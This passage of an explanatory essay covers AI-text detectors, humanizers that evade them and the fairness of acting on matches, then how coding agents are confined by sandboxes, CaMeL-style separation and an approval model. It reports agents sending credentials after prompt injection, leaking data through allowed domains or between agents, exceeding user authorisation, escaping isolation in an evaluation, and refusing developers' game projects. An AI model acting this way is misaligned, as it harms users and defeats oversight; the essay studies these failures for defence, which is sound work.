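The number of flagged accounts falls by about three-quarters, and the provider might announce that violations have fallen by as much. But the count would be the same whether the 1,710 people who dropped the marker kept breaking the rule or stopped:

| | Before the charge | 1,710 evade | 1,710 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts breaking the rule | 2,000 | 2,000 | 290 |
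| Rule-breakers flagged | 1,800 | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent users flagged | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 78% | 15% | 15% |
| Rule-breakers expected in a random audit of 1,000 accounts | 20 | 20 | 3 |

Precision is 15% in both of the last two columns. Even if the charge led almost everyone to comply, most of the people still paying it would be innocent.

A random audit can show whether people are evading the rule or complying with it. The provider picks 1,000 accounts at random, whether or not they carry the marker, and uses a slower method to examine the conduct itself. The audit should find about 20 rule-breakers if people are evading and about 3 if they are complying, and chance would rarely make the two results look alike. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen worked in a similar way, though the cars were not chosen at random.

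The auditors need a reliable way to judge each case other than searching for the detector's string, which would repeat its mistakes. At least 980 of the accounts they examine would be innocent, so the provider might use the results only to measure how well the rule works. An audit on this scale is also a poor deterrent. With a 1% chance of selection, the penalty would have to exceed $15,000 to outweigh a $150 gain from evading.

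### Early detectors of AI-written text

Schools, universities and publishers use software that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Researchers have measured how often these detectors flag human writing as AI-generated and how often they miss AI-generated text.

Many early detectors relied on *perplexity*, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

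The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. Simplifying the American essays raised their rate to 57%. Cheats could exploit the same weakness. At first the detectors caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but after it rewrote them in "literary language", they caught no more than 13%.

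Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, an old model. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported finding a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Turnitin had an interest in that result, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* says the company declined to make its detector available for testing.

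### How often current detectors accuse human writers

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. At a cut-off score of 0.5, the detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%, while an older open-source detector flagged 95%.

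Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. A detector that flagged none of the 495 could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean 600 false accusations in 100,000 honest essays. Each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages that AI models wrote from a short prompt.

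Published novelists are also unlike the writers Liang and colleagues worried about. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide better evidence about those writers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, and it flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They found no sign that it made more mistakes with international applicants or with applicants who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but the dates of the essays provide a check that doesn't depend on the company.

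*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports less reassuring results for publicly available detectors. The study used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. On those from before 2023, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers applied one cut-off to all 13, which may explain some of the worst figures, and tested no commercial products. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Their comparison of the original and edited versions is more informative. After human editing, one detector flagged more of the texts and another flagged fewer, although the writers and content were the same.

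Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering can't eliminate false accusations, because an assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. Let β be the share of AI texts that the detector catches, α the chance that it flags an honest text by this student, and d the distance between the student's writing and the AI's, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The argument relies on a standard inequality:

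α ≥ β − d

If the detector catches 95% of AI texts and d is 0.9 for some student, it will flag at least 5% of that student's honest work. The near-zero error rates in the recent tests suggest that few people write this much like AI. But those rates are averages, so there could still be a student who does, and that student would face the same risk with every essay.

### How often rewritten text escapes

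Companies also sell *humanizers*, programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Epoch AI instead gave each model five passages by an author and asked it to write in the same style.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested a third method. They had an AI model rewrite each of 642 academic abstracts in three ways, then passed the results through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. All three studies tested Pangram and GPTZero. The figures for human text below exclude Karr and colleagues' recent abstracts, whose authors might have used AI.

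| Study and method of evasion | Detector | Human text flagged | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT | Pangram | 0% | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT | GPTZero | 0.7% | 26–77% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Pangram | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | GPTZero | 0% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues, Undetectable AI | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
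| Karr and colleagues, Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 0% | 96% |

Pangram caught nearly everything that StealthGPT had rewritten but almost nothing that Undetectable AI had. The studies used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram, so the humanizers may not account for the whole difference. But a cheat needs only one humanizer that the detector misses, and anyone with access to the detector can test a draft before handing it in.

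Humanizing can introduce errors. In one example from Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT rewrote a news story and added a state employee and a court defeat that weren't in the AI's version. A student who didn't check the result could hand in nonsense. Karr and colleagues didn't test whether their humanized abstracts kept their meaning. Crude rewriting can also make text easier to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which plain paraphrasing had this effect with one detector, while paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores evaded even robust detectors.

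Karr and colleagues also tested lighter use of AI, in which a model only revised the wording of published abstracts. Neither detector flagged any of the 2013–15 abstracts as published, but after the revision Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures after revision were 80% and 49%. On these numbers, an author who only has AI polish a text is much more likely to be caught than one who has AI write the whole text and then humanizes it.

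Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human. They present this polishing as honest, but it goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many teachers would forbid it. These flags are false positives where the rules allow such polishing, but where they don't, the detector is catching the mildest offenders and missing the worst.

### The burden on honest people

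A stricter rule can cost honest people something even if it never wrongly rejects them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* defines a rule's *social burden* as the average of the least that each deserving person would have to spend to qualify. If f is the rule, Y = 1 marks the deserving, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing features x to x′, the burden is:

B(f) = average of [lowest c(x, x′) for which f accepts x′], over people with Y = 1

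In the earlier example, a school wanted to admit families that owned at least 100 books, but families could buy up to 59 more at $10 each. Suppose the deserving families own 100, 130 or 160 books, in equal numbers. With a threshold of 100, they pay nothing. A threshold of 159 keeps out every family that started with fewer than 100 books. But the deserving families must then spend $590, $290 and nothing, respectively, or about $293 on average.

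The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't become more accurate against gaming without raising this burden. An intermediate threshold of 130 would cut the average burden to $100 but also admit families that started with 71 to 99 books.

A stricter rule can burden some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the score needed for a loan therefore widened the gap between what the two groups would have to spend to qualify. That gap was calculated from an assumed cost for each extra point, not from what people actually spent.

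For honest students, the burden is mostly having to prove that they wrote their own essays. They may save drafts, record their keystrokes or avoid words that sound machine-written. If 2% of students cheat, 49 honest students have to do this for every cheat. Their precautions may also backfire. In 2023, a non-native writer could have lowered the risk of a false accusation by asking ChatGPT for better vocabulary, but the 2026 results suggest that doing so would now raise it.

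### What should follow a match

How severe a response should be depends on how many of the people it reaches are guilty. Let T be the number of rule-breakers flagged, F the number of innocent people flagged, g the benefit of acting against a rule-breaker and h the harm of doing the same to an innocent person. Acting on every match is worthwhile only if:

h/g < T/F

In the invented example, T/F falls from 3.6 to 0.18 after people adapt. A charge that harms an innocent customer as much as it gains from a guilty one therefore passes the test at first but fails it badly later, so a provider that sets a penalty at launch needs to review it.

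A log entry does almost no harm if nobody acts on it, and it helps the provider find patterns. A warning causes an innocent person some worry and tells a guilty one that something gave them away. Charges and bans need much stronger evidence. A refund can reverse most of the harm of a charge, as it eventually did with the $200.98 in the HERMES.md case, but a student who loses a place at university may never get it back.

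The provider can have a person check each case after the warning and before a charge. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90% of the guilty and 90% of the innocent. Of the 590 flagged accounts, they would find 81 rule-breakers and 50 innocent users guilty. This would raise precision from 15% to 62%, which is still too low to justify a ban.

Reviewers also need evidence that the detector didn't use. Rereading a suspicious essay is a weak check. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which essays came from AI. If an essay that GPTZero had classified as AI-written were paired with one it had classified as human-written, the officers would rate the first as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history and any declared use of AI, and asking the author to explain the work.

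A second detector offers limited protection against false accusations. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. The two disagreed on 118 articles, and GPTZero labelled 108 of these as human. Acting only when both agree should reduce false accusations, but detectors that look for similar features can make the same mistake, as all seven detectors did with 18 of the TOEFL essays.

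Without detectors, people would still be suspected of using AI. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI-written essays but didn't screen for them or investigate anyone. Applicants who used AI were still admitted less often than similar applicants who didn't, by an estimated 3.5 percentage points for a typical user. The researchers couldn't rule out other differences between the groups, but officers also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written. An applicant whom an officer wrongly suspected would never have known. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay, and it answered yes. A good detector with a proper procedure would be fairer than an officer's unspoken suspicion or ChatGPT's answer.

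### Secrecy against notice and appeal

The argument for keeping a detector secret is that its precision falls once rule-breakers learn what the marker is. In the example, it stays at 78% until then. If the provider explained each match, the first person it charged could tell everyone else. Secrecy also slows down rule-breakers who test for the marker, especially if the provider waits some weeks before acting on a match, because they then can't tell which change made the difference. During those weeks, a customer would keep running up charges without knowing it.

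But secrets tend to leak first to the people who profit from them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* mentions romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. An innocent user has no reason to join such a group. Once the marker leaks, the provider catches mostly innocent people, none of whom can see why they were caught.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student allegedly copied, and the student can dispute it. A detector of AI text usually gives only a score. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" might refer to the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. A student can't answer the accusation without knowing which. The developers whose game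 projects Claude refused similarly had to argue about an instruction that Anthropic hadn't published.

Without publishing its whole method, a provider can tell people that a match has occurred, what will happen next, and what evidence would clear them. Somebody who did not run the forbidden program could then offer records of what they did run. Such a notice reveals less than publishing the marker would, though a patient evader can still learn from repeated notices. An appeal also needs a reviewer with access to the evidence and the power to reverse the decision, which Anthropic's support desk lacked in April.

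Disclosing a marker does little harm to enforcement if rule-breakers need the marker, but a lot if they can change it without giving anything up. A marker that a provider has to keep secret will therefore usually lose its precision when the secret gets out. The provider can reasonably use such a marker to decide which accounts to examine, but it should base a charge or a ban on evidence it is willing to show the person concerned.

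A detector's error rate can be published even if the marker it looks for is kept secret. Jabarian and Imas want AI-text detectors audited routinely and the results published, because detectors, AI models and humanizers all keep changing. Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so a school also needs to record which version it used. Otherwise a student who appeals a month later may be unable to reproduce the score.

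## What built-in limits cost and where they fail

A built-in limit works without anyone having to judge whether a suspicious command was innocent. For example, a program that can't write outside one folder can't delete the user's other files. But the limit also restricts honest users, and if it gets in their way often enough, they will look for a way to remove it.

AI coding agents are a good test because they need the freedom to edit files and run commands on the user's machine. An agent can do damage by misunderstanding a request. An outsider can also plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called *prompt injection*.

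### Why lists of commands are weak

Suppose a user tries to protect some family photos by forbidding an agent to run `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The agent can still delete a photo with another command or a script, perhaps without intending to evade the rule. The table compares this denylist with a sandbox that lets the agent change files only in the project folder.

| What the agent runs | Denylist containing `rm` | Sandbox |
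|---|---|---|
| `rm` on a family photo | refused | refused |
| `find` with its delete option, on the same photo | allowed | refused |
| a Python script that deletes the photo | allowed | refused |
| `rm` on a temporary file in the project | refused | allowed |

An allowlist of commands has the same gap as the office's list of approved programs. A user who always allows Python has in effect allowed everything a Python script can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second AI model approves or blocks risky actions. When a user turns on this mode, Claude Code suspends any rules the user has set to allow Python or similar programs freely. Anthropic admits that its list of such programs will "inevitably be incomplete".

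Lists also check each command separately. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent might read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later permitted step.

Claude Code originally relied on its users to catch such problems, and asked for their approval before changing a file or running most commands. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

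### What the operating system refuses

A program that wants to open a file or connect to the internet has to go through the operating system. A sandbox enforces its limits at that point, so the name and wording of a command make no difference. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced such a sandbox for Claude Code, built on existing Linux and macOS tools. The sandbox also covers every script and program that the agent starts.

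The sandbox lets the agent change files only in the folder where it is working. Internet traffic has to pass through a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains. Anthropic says both limits are necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and one that could change any file could tamper with the sandbox and then reach the network.

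In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would now see eight. The figure comes from the product's maker and measures convenience rather than safety.

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to indicate an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

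OpenAI uses a similar design for its coding agent, Codex. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's computer has no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace. Within the workspace, it can't change the folder that holds the project's git history. In the cloud version, the setup stage can use the network and any passwords the project needs. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them.

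This design still uses command lists for exceptions. When a task needs something outside the sandbox, OpenAI lets users write rules that allow or forbid commands based on how they begin. OpenAI suggests that this is often better than widening the sandbox for everything, but the safety of these exceptions then depends on how well the rules are written.

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and couldn't help the user fix the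 problem. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out, so that the virtual machine held only the code the agent runs.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

A sandbox doesn't distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent email private data to an outsider. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by controlling where each instruction and piece of data comes from.

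Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to Priya, a colleague. An attacker has added a line to the notes that tells the agent to send them to an outside address. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a procedure that would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Priya.
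2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes as a value that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the record attached to the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

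The attacker's line may spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email because the plan contains only one. Untrusted text can influence only which of the branches already written by the planning model the program follows.

The records matter when an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. If the user had asked the agent to email everyone named in the notes, the attacker could have added an outsider's name. A policy against sending private notes outside the company would still stop that email, even if neither model recognised the attack.

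### How much work still gets done

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how this separation affects performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the task completion rate of five models was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than without a defence. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it was 13.4 points lower. Most of the failures came from having to plan in advance. A CaMeL agent can do only what its plan allows for, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

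In a separate test of prompt injection, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against an undefended GPT-5.5, so this test showed no benefit for GPT-5.5 users to offset the lost tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large competition.

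These experiments used CaMeL without any security policy. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL with policy checks completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) on simulated banking tasks, about half as many as without them.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative called RANDORI, which always enforces its checks but lets a plan explicitly approve the use of an untrusted value. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can approve the payment details before the agent reads them. Anyone who reviews the plan can see these exceptions. Without this option, RANDORI completed noticeably fewer tasks.

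TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, has the agent write its actions as short programs in Scala. Secret files arrive in a wrapper that lets a program process the contents but not reveal them. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that would leak the secret contents. The agent can still read ordinary results and adjust its next steps, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance.

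| System and tasks | Compared with | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks, industrial maintenance | no defence | 21.6 points fewer on average |
| CaMeL with policy checks, banking | CaMeL without the checks | about half as many |
| RANDORI, banking | CaMeL without the checks | about the same |
| TACIT, customer service | ordinary tool use | 0.8 to 3.7 points more |
| TACIT, software repairs | ordinary tool use | 41.7% against 43.3% |

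The last two rows suggest that agents can write programs under TACIT's restrictions almost as well as they use ordinary tools, and sometimes better. Neither test was about secrets, so the results don't show that agents can protect secrets without performing worse. On the general prompt-injection tasks that researchers had used to test CaMeL, TACIT's completion rates were only comparable to CaMeL's.

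Odersky and colleagues also ran a test with secret files. With the protection on, two models leaked no secrets in 131 trials each and still completed at least 90% of the legitimate tasks. With it off, the model MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in response to 8 of 11 malicious requests. The test covered only the kind of leak that TACIT is designed to prevent, but it shows that a limit can protect users of a model that is easy to deceive.

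Another way to reduce the burden of these limits is to ask the user for approval only when an action fails a check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that this cut requests for approval by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The researchers assumed that the person would stop every harmful action, which is doubtful if people approve 93% of requests. Tracking data also takes computing time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says that the delay makes many of these methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

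### Paths the designers missed

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and passed it on safely as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

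Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and refusing any instruction that contained data from a tool. No attack in their tests succeeded after that, but the change lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

The record of a value's source can also be incomplete. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. Garby and colleagues show that when the balance is high and the program skips the change, CaMeL leaves `rich` unmarked because nothing secret was written to it, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. They also give a computer-checked proof that their own system closes gaps of this kind.

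Timing caused a different failure in Claude Code, one of complete mediation. Before it works in a new folder, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the contents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In one case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, and the settings could contain a command. Anthropic changed the order so that the question came first.

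In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI evaluation reached outside systems.

Anthropic's experience suggests looking for such gaps in custom-written software. The widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but in its most serious incident, a program it had written itself to check internet destinations failed. That fits Anderson's requirement that people be able to test a security mechanism completely, since established software has had more testing.

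### Harm through permitted channels

That incident involved Claude Cowork, whose list of approved destinations had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The program let the files through because their destination was on the list.

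The allowlist had approved a domain name, which also allowed every service at that domain. Anthropic fixed the problem by admitting only requests that carried the login token for the current session. An attacker's account has a different token, so the new check blocks the upload even though the destination is the same.

A narrower permission can't help when the user has authorised the harmful action itself. Attackers succeeded against RANDORI in only two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the description. To stop this, the agent would have had to judge the file suspicious or refuse all payments based on files. Refusing all such payments would also have prevented the agent from doing what the user wanted.

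A sandbox has the same limitation inside the project folder. It can stop an agent from deleting family photos stored elsewhere, but it allows an edit that ruins a chapter as well as the rewrite the user wanted. Keeping earlier versions, as git does, makes such mistakes easier to undo.

### Limits that people remove

Claude Code has an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex has one that switches off both its approvals and its sandbox. OpenAI advises against using the Codex option, which has the short name `--yolo`. It has some good uses, such as when the agent is already inside another isolated environment. But someone tired of interruptions can also use it just to avoid them, much as a worker with a quota may remove the guard from a saw.

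An employer can take this choice away from staff, since both companies let administrators enforce settings across an organisation. But someone working alone on their own computer can always remove the sandbox or install a different agent, so the sandbox is a built-in limit on the agent but not on its owner. Makers therefore have to keep the sandbox convenient enough that people leave it on.

### Conduct that has no checkpoint

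The operating system can limit file access because every program on the computer has to go through it to open a file. Many rules cover conduct that doesn't pass through any such point. Napster's searches went through a central index, but Gnutella had no equivalent. A university can supervise an exam room, but it can't control every computer on which a student might write an essay.

A checkpoint may not reveal what a rule is meant to catch. Anthropic received every request that Hermes sent but couldn't reliably tell that they came from Hermes. A sandbox can control where an agent saves a video game but can't tell whether the game copies somebody else's. Rules that depend on such distinctions need some form of judgment or detection.

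### Detection behind the limit

The case for built-in limits allows for some failures, because an added detector can catch what gets through and warn the operator that the limit needs repair. Suppose a limit stops 99% of 1,000 harmful attempts, and a detector catches 83% of the rest. Ten attempts get past the limit, and about two of them go unnoticed. This assumes that whatever gets an attempt past the limit doesn't also help it evade the detector.

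The 83% comes from the model that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A wrong block usually does little harm, because Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

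This detector evaluates what a command would do instead of how it is written. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the detector checks the script's contents. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the detector, so the agent can't argue that a dangerous action is safe. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

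Isolation can make this second layer harder to operate. Many companies run monitoring software on employees' computers, but it can't detect what Claude Cowork does inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a record of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Codex can also send activity records to a company's own systems, but OpenAI leaves this off by default.

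Logs don't always reveal a failure. If an agent sends private files through an approved service, the log may show only an ordinary, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the successful prompt in an internal chat channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that channel. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.
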